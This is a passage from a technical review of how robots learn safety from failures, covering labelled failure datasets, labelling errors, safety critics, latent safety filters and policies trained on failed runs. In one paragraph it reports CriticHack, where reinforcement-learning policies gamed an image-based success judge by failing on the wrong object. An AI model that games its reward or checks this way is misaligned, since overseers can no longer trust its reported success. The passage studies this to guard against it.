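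The resulting dataset, GuardianFail-36k, has over 36,000 examples, split evenly between successes and failures. About 21,000 come from simulation and 16,000 from real recordings. Pacaud and colleagues used it to train Guardian, a vision-language model that checks a robot's plan and compares images from before and after each step.

Guardian recognised 91% of successful steps but only 76% of failed ones across four test sets. It caught 96% of failures where nothing had changed, but only 61% of those where the object ended up in the wrong place or state. In a check of 300 examples, most of its errors came from misdescribing the images rather than reasoning badly about them.

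Guardian then supervised a real arm on three tasks: putting food in a box, arranging fruit and stacking cups. When Guardian detected a failure, the robot could replan or retry up to three times. In half the runs, a person moved or swapped objects to disrupt the robot.

| Supervision | Successes in 60 undisturbed runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Same vision-language model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
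| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

Some of the improvement comes from allowing retries. But the untrained model could also trigger retries, so comparing it with Guardian suggests that the constructed examples helped, including the step-by-step explanations that Guardian learned to write.

The method is less useful for learning about damage. The altered real recordings contain no new spills, drops or hard contacts, because the robot never actually failed. Guardian also gets no information about what happens between its two images, so if the robot squeezed a cup far too hard but placed it correctly, the attempt would look like a success.

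### Failures that cameras miss

Cameras are often better than joint sensors at spotting a wrong result. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested this entirely in simulation, with a two-armed robot performing two tasks. For each task, Bedi kept 500 runs that the robot's own check had marked as successful, but 238 of the cube-transfer runs and 159 of the peg-insertion runs had actually failed.

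A detector using joint speeds caught 97% of the false successes in the transfer task but only 65% in insertion. A detector using the final camera image caught 99% in transfer and 94% in insertion. The joint-speed results are probably too optimistic for a real robot, because they depended on tiny differences that normal sensor noise would hide. Detecting failures from the camera image was easy because the object's position in it was enough to reveal most of them.

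Ordinary camera images are less reliable for labelling when the harm isn't visible in them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied this on a real arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. A frame counted as unsafe when the wax averaged more than about 72°C on an infrared camera. A simple classifier using ordinary images matched 87% of these labels, but most frames were safe. Averaging its accuracy on safe and unsafe frames gives 63%, where guessing would give 50%. With infrared images, the average was 98%.

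The missing information also affected the robot's behaviour. A safety filter trained only on ordinary images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used infrared lifted it every time. A third filter learned to predict infrared images during training but used only the ordinary camera afterwards. It also lifted the pan every time, though often earlier than necessary. An extra sensor can therefore be worth installing for data collection even if the finished robot won't have it.

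Sometimes a camera shows harm only after it has happened. Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and labelled a spill when more than five grains were visible. The camera identified spills well, but in over half of the movements that caused one, a model using only the camera had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. With a touch sensor on the finger, the model made that mistake only once in 50 trials.

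### How wrong labels move the boundary

If a violation is labelled late, the unsafe states before the label are recorded as safe. The cable in the earlier example has a limit of five newtons, and the force on it rises by 50 newtons a second. If the labeller marks the violation a tenth of a second late, the force has already reached ten newtons, and a model trained on that label would learn a limit twice as high as the true one. Approaching the limit ten times more slowly reduces the error from five newtons to half a newton. If the label is too early, the robot learns to avoid states that are still safe.

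Researchers often label the moments just before a takeover as unsafe, which is a common source of late labels because operators take time to react. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), the operator took an average of two seconds to react to undesired behaviour, or about 15 robot actions. A cup that began to slip would already be broken by then. Marking a longer period before the takeover as unsafe would include the mistake, but also many harmless actions.

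Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found in simulation that late takeovers were less effective than prompt ones at teaching a policy to avoid errors. In their method, the operator reports afterwards roughly how late each takeover was. The method then compares stretches of recording that led to takeovers with others that didn't, to estimate which actions caused the problem.

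Missing labels also shift the boundary towards danger. Suppose that at some lifting speed a fraction $p$ of lifts spill, and the labeller overlooks a fraction $q$ of the spills. With enough data, a classifier will estimate the risk as $(1-q)p$. If it calls a lift unsafe when this estimate exceeds one half, the real risk at its boundary is

$$p = \frac{1}{2(1-q)}.$$

If the labeller catches every spill, the classifier classes a lift as unsafe when its risk of a spill is above 50%. If the labeller misses 30% of spills, that threshold rises to 71%, and if the labeller misses half, the classifier never classes a lift as unsafe.

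Random mistakes in both directions do less harm in this model. If a fraction $r$ of all labels are flipped, the estimate becomes $r + (1-2r)p$, which still equals one half when $p$ is one half. As long as $r$ is below one half, the boundary doesn't move, but finding it takes more data. Inconsistent rules can move the boundary. If one labeller marks the cup run as unsafe from 5.6 seconds and another from 6.0, the frames in between get contradictory labels, and the learned boundary depends on how many runs each person labelled.

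*PAVE* (2026) measured how random labelling errors affect task success. Flipping 10% of the labels on a policy's runs reduced success on a set of simulated tasks from 87.0% to 83.8%, and flipping 20% reduced it to 82.7%. According to the paper, systematic errors on rare recovery states are a separate risk that this test doesn't cover.

Evidence from actual labelling errors is harder to interpret. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the estimated share of mislabelled runs varied from 2.7% to 68.8% across four search tasks. The task with the lowest share had the best search results, but the task with the highest share came second. The tasks differed in difficulty, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the labels.

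Systematic labelling errors can get worse during reinforcement learning, because the policy learns to produce whatever the labels reward. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies on a simulated drawer task using scores from a model that judged success from images. Task success rose, but so did the number of runs in which the robot failed by handling the wrong object. With the simulator's exact success labels, only task success rose. One success test in the study accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes. Collecting more labels from the same source would repeat this error, so researchers need to check a sample of each failure type against a person's judgement or a separate sensor.

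## How does a robot learn from unsafe examples what to avoid?

Once the recordings are labelled, the robot has to learn to recognise actions that lead to a violation while it can still choose a better one. Researchers have used recorded violations to teach this in two main ways. One is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to end in a violation. The other is a reachability-based filter, which estimates whether the robot could still avoid the violation if it acted as well as possible. Both methods let the task policy control the robot and override it only when its next action is judged dangerous.

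### How a safety critic spreads risk backwards

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the robot a task policy, which learns to earn reward regardless of safety, and a recovery policy, which learns only to reduce risk. A safety critic determines at every step which policy controls the robot.

The critic learns from recorded transitions, each of which holds a state, an action, the next state and a safety label. The label $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ violates the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The critic's estimate should satisfy

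$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

In a violating state, the risk is 1. In any other state, it is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ that makes violations further in the future count for less. The average is over both the actions the robot would choose and their random outcomes.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a gripper is certain to hit an obstacle in three steps. The collision scores 1, the step before it 0.9, the step before that 0.81, and the current step 0.729. If half of such moves end in a collision, the current step scores about 0.36. With $\gamma = 1$, the score would be the probability of ever violating the constraint.

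The critic starts training with poor guesses, and each update moves a guess closer to the right-hand side of the equation. Estimated risk therefore spreads backwards from the recorded violations to earlier actions. The critic needs unsafe examples because, if every label in the data is 0, it can satisfy the equation by giving every action a risk of zero.

When the task policy proposes an action, the critic scores it. If the score is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses a different one. The discount $\gamma$ and the threshold together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on their physical robot. With these settings, a collision that is sure to happen in five steps scores 0.0503, just enough to trigger the recovery policy, while one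 six steps away scores 0.028 and doesn't trigger it.

### Why the violations come first

Thananjeyan and colleagues collect constraint violations before the task policy starts exploring, using a simple script or human supervision. Without these examples, the critic would have to learn from the task policy's own uncontrolled accidents. The recordings only need to show ways of violating the constraint, not how to do the task. The critic and the recovery policy train on them first, then continue learning from the robot's new experience.

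The early training mattered more than the later updates in a simulated task where a robot had to pull a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any. Performance dropped sharply without the early training, but much less without the later updates. The researchers normally used 20,000 recorded transitions for this task, 363 of which contained a violation. Results remained good with 1,000 transitions and became clearly worse with fewer.

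Replacing the task policy's actions creates a problem for its training. Say the task policy proposes moving right, towards an obstacle, and the recovery policy moves the gripper left instead. If the task policy trains on the action the robot carried out, it learns only what happens when the gripper moves left, so it may keep proposing to move right.

The solution is to relabel the transition. The software replaces "left" with the original proposal, "right", in the task policy's training data, but keeps the actual outcome. The task policy then learns that proposing to move right at this spot gets it no closer to the target. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot took, because they have to learn what actions physically do. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the simulated block task. As with force limits, the recording has to include both the proposed and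 the executed action.

Relabelling may make the task policy dangerous if someone later removes the recovery policy, because the task policy learns while the recovery policy corrects its mistakes.

### A test on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. The cables that drive the arms make their movements somewhat imprecise. The robot had to use small images from an overhead camera to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. A separate neural network detected collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions.

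To collect violations, the researchers placed the tip at random positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. This produced 6,000 transitions, of which 649 (11%) included a violation. They then trained each method three times. One comparison method ignored the constraint, and another added the critic's risk estimate to the task policy's objective as a penalty.

Each method's score was its number of successes divided by its number of violations, with one added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL reportedly scored about three times as high as the next-best method. A method with many violations can still score well if it also has many successes, but Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations than the other two methods. The size of its advantage is uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

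None of the remaining violations on the surgical robot happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. In the simulated block task, at least 95% happened after the recovery policy had taken over, so the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. More unsafe examples near the missed collisions would help with the first problem. For the second, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a person when the critic detects danger.

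### Learning how hard to push

On the surgical robot, any contact with an obstacle was a violation. That rule doesn't work for tasks that require contact, such as inserting a plug, so *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) extended Recovery RL to a constraint on contact force. A robot arm holds a 30 mm wide peg and finds its way by touch alone through a maze with a 50 mm wide channel, a task that represents laying cables in wall slots. The peg may touch the walls and push obstacles aside, but the contact force must stay below a threshold.

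The policy sets how far the target moves, up to 3 cm along each axis, and how stiff the arm's spring is, from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall blocks the peg along one axis, a 3 cm move produces a steady push of 9 newtons with the softest spring and 30 newtons with the stiffest. By adjusting the stiffness, the policy can push lightly against walls and firmly against movable obstacles.

The critic receives the proposed action and the six force and torque readings from the wrist, but not the peg's position. Zhang and colleagues left out the position so that the critic would learn how force relates to danger instead of memorising where the walls are.

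The violation data for SRL-VIC came from simulation. A script moved the peg to one of six areas in the maze and then pushed it in a random direction. Only 185 of the 40,018 transitions contained a violation. The researchers then trained four versions three times each, with 1,500 attempts each time. A version with the spring fixed at 300 newtons per metre had the fewest violations, but it got stuck at the obstacles. SRL-VIC had the best ratio of successes to violations, and its final policy completed 100 simulated runs without a violation.

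On a real arm, with piles of bolts as obstacles, the policy completed four of five runs and got stuck at a turn in the other. After the researchers added noise to the simulated readings and retrained it, it completed six of six. In a maze with a different shape, it failed to find the exit but didn't exceed the force limit. These results are encouraging, but there were too few runs to reliably detect a rare violation. The critic also never learned from a violation on the real arm.

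The published settings appear to give the critic very little warning time. With $\gamma = 0.65$, a violation that is certain to occur at the next step scores 0.65 under the equation, which is below the switching threshold of 0.7. Either the software counts a violation one step earlier than the equation does, or the critic's estimates are too high. In the first case, an accurate critic would switch to the recovery policy only when the next move is likely to break the limit.

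### The latent safety filter, step by step

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues also replaces dangerous actions, but it learns from images which actions are dangerous and doesn't need a person to demonstrate how to recover.

1. **Learn to predict.** A world model turns each camera image into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers that describes the scene. For the physical robot, the researchers used an existing image model to produce these numbers. They trained a second network to predict the next latent state from the last three frames and the robot's action.
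2. **Learn to recognise failure.** A classifier gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$. Training pushes the margin above a positive value $\delta$ for images labelled safe and below $-\delta$ for images labelled as failures.
3. **Look for a way out.** The robot practises avoiding failure inside the world model by reinforcement learning. This produces a safety policy and an estimate of the value that defined the unsafe set earlier, now computed from latent states:
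$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\},$$
where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. Any spills during this practice are imaginary, so the real robot makes no further mess.
4. **Check each action.** Before the robot acts, the world model predicts the result of the task policy's proposal. If the value of that result is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise, it takes the safety policy's action.

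An example shows how this formula finds the last chance to act. Suppose an arm is lifting an open bag of sweets by its closed end. The margin is the distance in centimetres between the opening and the sweet nearest to it, and it is negative once sweets have fallen out. At each of four moments, the arm can keep lifting or brake.

| Moment | Margin $\ell$ | Value if it keeps lifting | Value if it brakes | $V$ |
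|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The calculation starts at D and works backwards. At D, the sweets are on the table and nothing can bring them back, so $V = -3$. At C, they are still 2 cm inside the bag but moving too fast to stop in time. More lifting leads to D, and braking only makes the spill smaller, so $V = \min\{2, \max(-3,-1)\} = -1$. At B, braking stops the sweets 1 cm from the opening, so $V = \min\{4, \max(-1,1)\} = 1$. At A, braking leaves them 5 cm inside, so $V = \min\{6, \max(1,5)\} = 5$.

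B is therefore the last moment when braking works. The failure classifier would accept both B and C, because no sweets have fallen out yet. A filter with a threshold of zero lets the arm lift from A to B, then makes it brake at B because the next lift would lead to C. A threshold of 1.5 cm would make it brake at A. On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, which leaves some room for errors and delays.

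### What will happen and what could still happen

A safety critic would give different values for the same lift, because its estimate depends on how the robot currently behaves. If the robot always keeps lifting, the risk of lifting with $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.729 at A, 0.81 at B and 0.9 at C. If the robot has learned to brake at B every time, the risk of lifting at A falls to zero, even though the arm and the bag haven't changed. The values in the table stay the same in both cases because they describe the best the arm could do.

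This gives the reachability value a natural boundary at zero. A critic's score is harder to interpret because it mixes likelihood with delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score of 0.31 can mean a certain violation 11 steps away or a 35% chance of one at the next step, and no threshold on the score can separate the two cases.

The critic has the advantage of estimating what the robot's actual recovery policy will achieve, taking into account that policy's mistakes. A positive reachability value means only that a safe action exists, and a poorly trained safety policy may not find it.

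Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a safety critic called SQRL on a simulated task, lifting a green block from between two red ones. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier, and both supervised the same task policy, which had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks but still toppled them often. The researchers ran each method 50 times with different starting positions.

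| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled blocks in 11 runs with the stricter critic and in 10 with the latent filter, so the two were almost equally good at preventing harm. But unlike the filter, the critic did this mainly by stopping the robot from finishing its task. Halving the critic's threshold prevented three violations and left 33 more runs unfinished.

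The test shows that the critic's threshold was difficult to set. It doesn't cleanly compare current behaviour with the best available behaviour, because the researchers trained the critic on a policy that always tried to minimise risk. Both methods therefore evaluated a robot doing its best to avoid harm.

### Skittles on a real arm

For the physical study with the open bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories to train the world model:

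- In 1,000, the arm made random movements.
- In 150, a person picked up the bag without spilling anything.
- In another 150, a person picked it up and spilled sweets on the table.

Only 12% of the recordings were deliberate spills, although some random movements may have caused spills too. The world model learns the effects of many different actions from the random movements, and learns from the demonstrations what happens when the arm lifts the bag.

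One researcher labelled all 1,300 recordings by hand in about two and a half hours, or seven seconds each. This was quick because the researcher only had to mark the frame in each recording where the spill became visible.

The researchers also needed a task policy that would spill sweets reliably, so that the filter had something to prevent. They recorded 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. The policy trained on these demonstrations then used the same motion on an open bag. Sealing the bag avoided 100 more spills, but the world model still needed the 150 real spills to learn that sweets fall out.

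They recorded 15 runs with the filter and 15 without it. With the filter, the reported violation rate fell from 73.4% to 26.4%. These rates correspond to 11 and 4 runs, a reduction of 63.6%.

These numbers are small, but if the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the filter probably helped. How much it helped is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the spill rate runs from 8% to 55% with the filter and from 45% to 92% without it. The runs also tested only one trained filter, so they don't show how much the results would vary if it were retrained.

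The spills were also smaller with the filter. Without it, the policy often lost around 85% of the bag. Three of the four spills with the filter involved a single sweet, and the fourth involved 24% of the bag. This is a large improvement for a bag of sweets, but a smaller violation may be no better for a constraint such as "never drop the glass".

A useful filter should also not interfere with a good policy. The researchers trained a second policy on 100 careful demonstrations, in which a person gripped the middle of the bag. This policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter. When a person steered the arm with the filter on, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end and slowed a side-to-side swing, but let the person lift the bag by its open end.

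The researchers counted only runs in which the policy grasped the bag, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the filter sometimes prevented a grasp, those runs would be missing.

### Showing the robot what to avoid

The original filter learns one constraint. To make the robot avoid something else, someone has to train a new classifier and recompute the values. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image. For example, to keep chocolates out of one corner of a table, the user shows the robot a picture of chocolates in that corner.

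AnySafe replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a measure of similarity. A small network learns to compare the current scene with the user's image, and the margin falls as the two become more alike. During training, the software picks random images from the robot's recordings and treats each as something to avoid. This trains the filter on thousands of possible constraints, and every recording can provide an unsafe example for one of them.

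Someone still has to set the threshold for how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. Agrawal and colleagues set it from labelled examples using a statistical method called conformal calibration. A person labels pairs of images that should count as the same failure, and the software ranks the pairs from most to least similar. With 99 pairs and a target of catching 90% of failures, it sets the threshold at the similarity of the 90th pair. If new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones, at least 90% of them will meet the threshold on average.

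The researchers trained the world model for a real arm that swept chocolates with a brush, using 1,000 random trajectories and 300 in which a person steered. They then replayed 30 sweeps towards different forbidden regions. With AnySafe, the chocolates were too close to the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. Three filters of the original kind, each trained for one fixed region, did worse. When the forbidden region lay between two of the fixed ones, only AnySafe detected it.

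This flexibility doesn't seem to reduce performance much. In a simulated driving task, AnySafe kept a car out of the forbidden area from 92.4% of the starting positions where that was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on a single area.

AnySafe is well suited to constraints on where objects are, because a violation, such as a chocolate in the wrong corner, is harmless and easy to record. Agrawal and colleagues note that the method adapts only to images in the world model's training data, so that data must still include images of a spill or a breakage if the robot is to avoid one.

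### Correcting an action without replacing it

The filters so far either accept the task policy's action or discard it. Discarding it can prevent a spill, but can also keep the robot from ever picking up the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues wanted a filter that makes the smallest correction needed (*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, 2025).

A control barrier function is a safety score that limits how fast the robot may approach danger. Leaving aside a small allowance for errors, the filter chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

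$$V(z') \ge \alpha V(z),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In the example of the bag, with a value of 5 and $\alpha = 0.8$, the next value must be at least 4, the one after that at least 3.2, and then 2.56. The robot can keep approaching the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

To apply this rule, the filter has to tell a slightly safer action from a slightly riskier one. The original latent filter is bad at this because its classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, so the margin stays high until just before a failure and then drops suddenly. The values follow the same pattern, so nearly every action looks equally safe until it is almost too late to prevent a failure.

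The other problem is that the values are learned mostly from the safety policy's data, and that policy may never grasp the bag. The filter then has to evaluate the task policy's attempts to grasp it, which are unlike anything in the training data.

The improved version, LatentCBF, addresses both problems. Its training penalises steep changes in the margin, so the margin slopes gradually even though it is learned from the same yes-or-no labels. It also mixes the task policy's actions into the imagined practice. On a real arm, 80% of runs completed the task safely with LatentCBF, compared with 38% with a switching filter. In one example, the switching filter kept the sweets in the bag but stopped the arm from lifting the bag, while LatentCBF guided the gripper to a safer grasp and the arm finished the lift.

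### Why none of this is a guarantee

Reachability analysis and control barrier functions can guarantee safety when the robot's dynamics and the constraint are known exactly. The learned versions use estimates instead. The world model can mispredict a movement, the classifier can miss a failure, and reinforcement learning only approximates the value function. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution would be safe only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier, and they make no formal claim about the filter they built.

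Searching for the best action can also make prediction errors worse, because the search favours actions that the world model wrongly predicts to be safe. Suppose the robot can choose among ten actions, all of which lead to a spill with a true value of −1. If each estimate is independently off by +2 or −2, with equal probability, the chance that at least one action looks safe is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%. Real errors aren't independent, but the search still tends to favour actions with overestimated values. Recording more real outcomes of those actions would reduce this tendency.

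The mathematical results for the newer methods have limits too. AnySafe's calibration covers the similarity between two images, but not the predicted value that the robot uses to decide whether to intervene. LatentCBF proves that values change gradually if the margin does, but the proof requires that nearby states don't drift apart much faster than the discount reduces the weight of future outcomes. With the original filter's discount of 0.9999, they could hardly drift apart at all. A block on the point of tipping violates this condition, because a tiny push determines whether it falls.

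Researchers can measure a learned filter's accuracy when the problem is simple enough to solve exactly. Nakamura and colleagues measured it for a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle and whose state was two coordinates and a heading. The latent filter mistook only about 1% of the unsafe states for safe ones, but its safety policy still hit the obstacle from 10 of 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable.

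An exact solution divides the possible states into a grid, which grows very quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, the car's grid has a million cells, but a grid for the joint angles of a seven-joint arm has 100 trillion, even without variables for the bag and the sweets. Researchers must therefore estimate the filter's errors from trials on the arm, including trials with objects that weren't in the training data. When they replaced the bag of Skittles with a stiffer bag of M&M's, the filter began to intervene but didn't prevent the spill.

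## What happens when the task policy itself is trained on failures?

A safety filter doesn't change the task policy, which may keep proposing the same hard pull on the bag. Training the policy on recorded failures could stop it from proposing the pull. But plain imitation learning treats every recorded action as correct, so researchers have to keep the policy from copying the failures.

### How a policy copies a bad grasp

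Suppose people record 100 demonstrations of moving a thin cup to a shelf. In 80 of them, the gripper holds the cup by its handle and nothing breaks. In the other 20, it grasps the cup by its rim, and 10 of those cups crack. Imitation learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

over all the recorded steps. If every run starts from the same state, this sum is greatest when the policy's choices match the frequencies in the data. The policy therefore grasps the rim 20% of the time and cracks 10% of the cups. Over ten cups, it has an 89% chance of grasping at least one by the rim.

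The formula does not depend on what happened after the grasp. Recording more demonstrations in the same proportions would only bring the policy closer to gripping the rim 20% of the time. A simpler policy that outputs a single action and minimises its squared error would learn the average of the demonstrated actions instead. If the rim were 5 cm above the handle, this policy would aim 1 cm above the handle, where no demonstrator gripped the cup.

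### Discarding failed runs, or parts of them

The simplest remedy is to delete the ten runs with cracked cups and train the policy to copy the other 90. Ten of those still show a rim grasp that happened to work, so the policy grasps the rim in 11% of runs and cracks 5.6% of the cups. Deleting every failure only roughly halves the damage, because the rim grasps that succeeded by luck look like good demonstrations.

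When the labeller misses a crack, a bad run stays among the examples the policy learns to copy. If the labeller misses three of the ten cracks, the policy grasps the rim in 14% of runs and cracks 7% of the cups. Deleting a good run by mistake is usually less serious, since it only shrinks the dataset.

Failed runs can also contain useful segments. A robot that drops the cup at the shelf may have approached and gripped it well. Researchers can train the policy to copy only those segments, but where they cut the run matters. Operators take time to react, so a dataset that keeps everything until the operator takes over also includes the mistake. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by dropping all of the policy's own actions from any run that a person had to correct.

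### Telling the policy which actions were good

Another remedy keeps the bad actions in the training data but adds a quality label to the policy's input. The policy learns to output the recorded action for a given situation and label, so it associates the rim grasps with the label "bad". When the robot is deployed, the software always sets the label to "good".

A label that only records how the run ended gives the same result as deleting the failures, because 11% of the successful runs contain a rim grasp. A more useful label compares the chance of success before and after the action. Let $V$ be this chance, judged from the current camera image. Before the grasp, $V = 0.9$, because 90 of the 100 runs succeeded. It rises to 1 once the gripper holds the handle, or falls to 0.5 once it holds the rim.

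The change in $V$ is called the action's advantage. It is +0.1 for the handle and −0.4 for every rim grasp, including the ten lucky ones. If only actions with a positive advantage are labeled "good", a policy that learned this perfectly would never choose the rim. The change has to be measured before the cup either cracks or survives, because afterwards $V = 1$ for the lucky runs too.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, apply this idea to a general-purpose robot model from Physical Intelligence. Their value function takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps remain until success, with failed runs counted as a very large number of steps. An action therefore gets a good label by making success more likely or faster. The policy receives the label as a line of text, which is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task and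 "Advantage: negative" otherwise.

The software can also exaggerate the effect of the label. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the policy without a label and $\pi(a \mid \text{good}, s)$ the policy with a good one. The adjusted policy chooses actions in proportion to

$$\pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{good}, s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the policy with the good label. In the cup example, with labels based only on outcomes, raising $\beta$ to 2 reduces rim grasps from 11% to 5.9%. But Amin and colleagues note that large values can push actions to extremes and make the robot behave aggressively. They used $\beta = 1$ by default and adjusted the threshold for a good label instead.

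The policy learns to copy any bad action wrongly labeled as good. Amin and colleagues label every human correction as good, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. But an operator without force feedback might save a slipping cup by squeezing it too hard, and the policy would then learn to squeeze too hard as well. Labels could instead describe the damage an action caused, as researchers have tried in a simulator called OopsieVerse.

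### What Physical Intelligence reports

The π∗0.6 experiments used a two-armed robot to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. In each round, the robot attempted the task, and people labelled each run as a success or a failure. In some runs, an operator also took over to correct mistakes. The researchers then retrained the value function and the policy on all the data collected for the task so far.

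Amin and colleagues report that this training more than doubled successful runs per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, compared with the same model before it had trained on its own runs. It also roughly halved the failure rate on both. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. These are the developer's own results, and they combine the effects of more successes, more failures and human corrections.

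A narrower test shows more clearly that a policy can unlearn a mistake. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it incorrectly. They counted a run as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, without any corrections or new demonstrations. This is encouraging for mistakes that do no damage when repeated, such as misfolding a shirt, but 1,200 attempts at lifting thin cups could break hundreds of them.

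Amin and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression, which copies all the actions but gives the poor ones little or no weight, nearly discarding them. With the same robot data on T-shirts and shorts, its success rate was reasonable, but the robot worked more slowly and completed far fewer runs per hour. Labelling bad actions therefore seems better than nearly ignoring them, at least on this task. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods started from models with different earlier training.

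### Learning values from successes and failures

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to output the action with the highest estimated value, not to copy the actions in the data. A failure lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to it, whether the robot or a person chose them.

HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, was an influential example of this on real arms. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to estimate

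$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $r$ is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. On tasks with a controllable gripper, the reward also included a small penalty for opening or closing it unnecessarily.

Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator corrects it through a SpaceMouse. The software keeps one dataset of demonstrations and another of the robot's own experience. It adds the operator's actions to both, but the policy's actions only to the second. Each training batch takes half its data from each dataset, so human actions appear more often, but the value function still estimates how good they are.

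Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation policies on tasks such as inserting a memory card, assembling a car dashboard and fitting a timing belt. For most tasks, the imitation policies received the same number of demonstrations, practice runs and corrections as HIL-SERL, but they learned by copying the corrections. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test run, usually 100 per task, while the imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% on average. HIL-SERL took an average of 5.4 seconds to complete a task, compared with 9.6 seconds for the imitation policies. Training took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt.

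Even after a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The results also depend on the task and set-up, since HIL-SERL did much worse in Stranghöner and colleagues' connector experiment.

Corrections were essential on some tasks but not others. When the robot started from 200 demonstrations but received no corrections, its success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The robot's own failures were therefore not enough to teach it the dashboard task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

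Reinforcement learning can amplify labelling errors, as in *CriticHack*, so the reward has to be accurate. Luo and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise success, typically from 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The classifier was usually more than 95% accurate, and they collected extra examples where it made mistakes. They also advise operators not to rely on long takeovers that end in success, because these make the estimated values too high and can destabilise training.

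A policy can learn the wrong behavior even from a perfectly accurate reward if that reward measures only the task. Suppose the reward in the cup example checks only that the cup is on the shelf, cracked or not. If a rim grasp finishes in 20 steps and a handle grasp in 30, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the rim grasp has a discounted return of 0.82 and the handle grasp 0.74. The policy learns to choose the rim every time and cracks half the cups, five times as many as the policy that copied everything.

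### Comparing a failure with its closest success

A missed grasp can look almost identical to a good one until the gripper rises without the cup. *WorldGuide* trains a world model to notice such small differences, then uses it to guide a policy that copies only expert actions. The training has three stages:

1. The world model learns to predict what follows both successful and failed actions. A model that has seen only successes may predict that the cup will rise even after the gripper misses it.
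2. For each successful segment, the software looks for the most similar failed segment of the same task, close to the moment the failure began. If the model's predictions for the two are less than a set distance apart, training pushes them further apart.
3. The policy learns to copy expert actions, with an added penalty when the world model predicts that its own action will lead somewhere different from the expert's.

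Training never uses a failed action as a target output, so it does not teach the policy to copy failures. A wrong label can still harm training by distorting the penalty. The failure onset times come from a vision-language model, and people checked only a random sample. If an onset time is wrong, training may push apart two segments in which the task was still going well.

Simulated tests on 12 tasks for a two-armed robot help separate the effect of the failures from the rest of the method:

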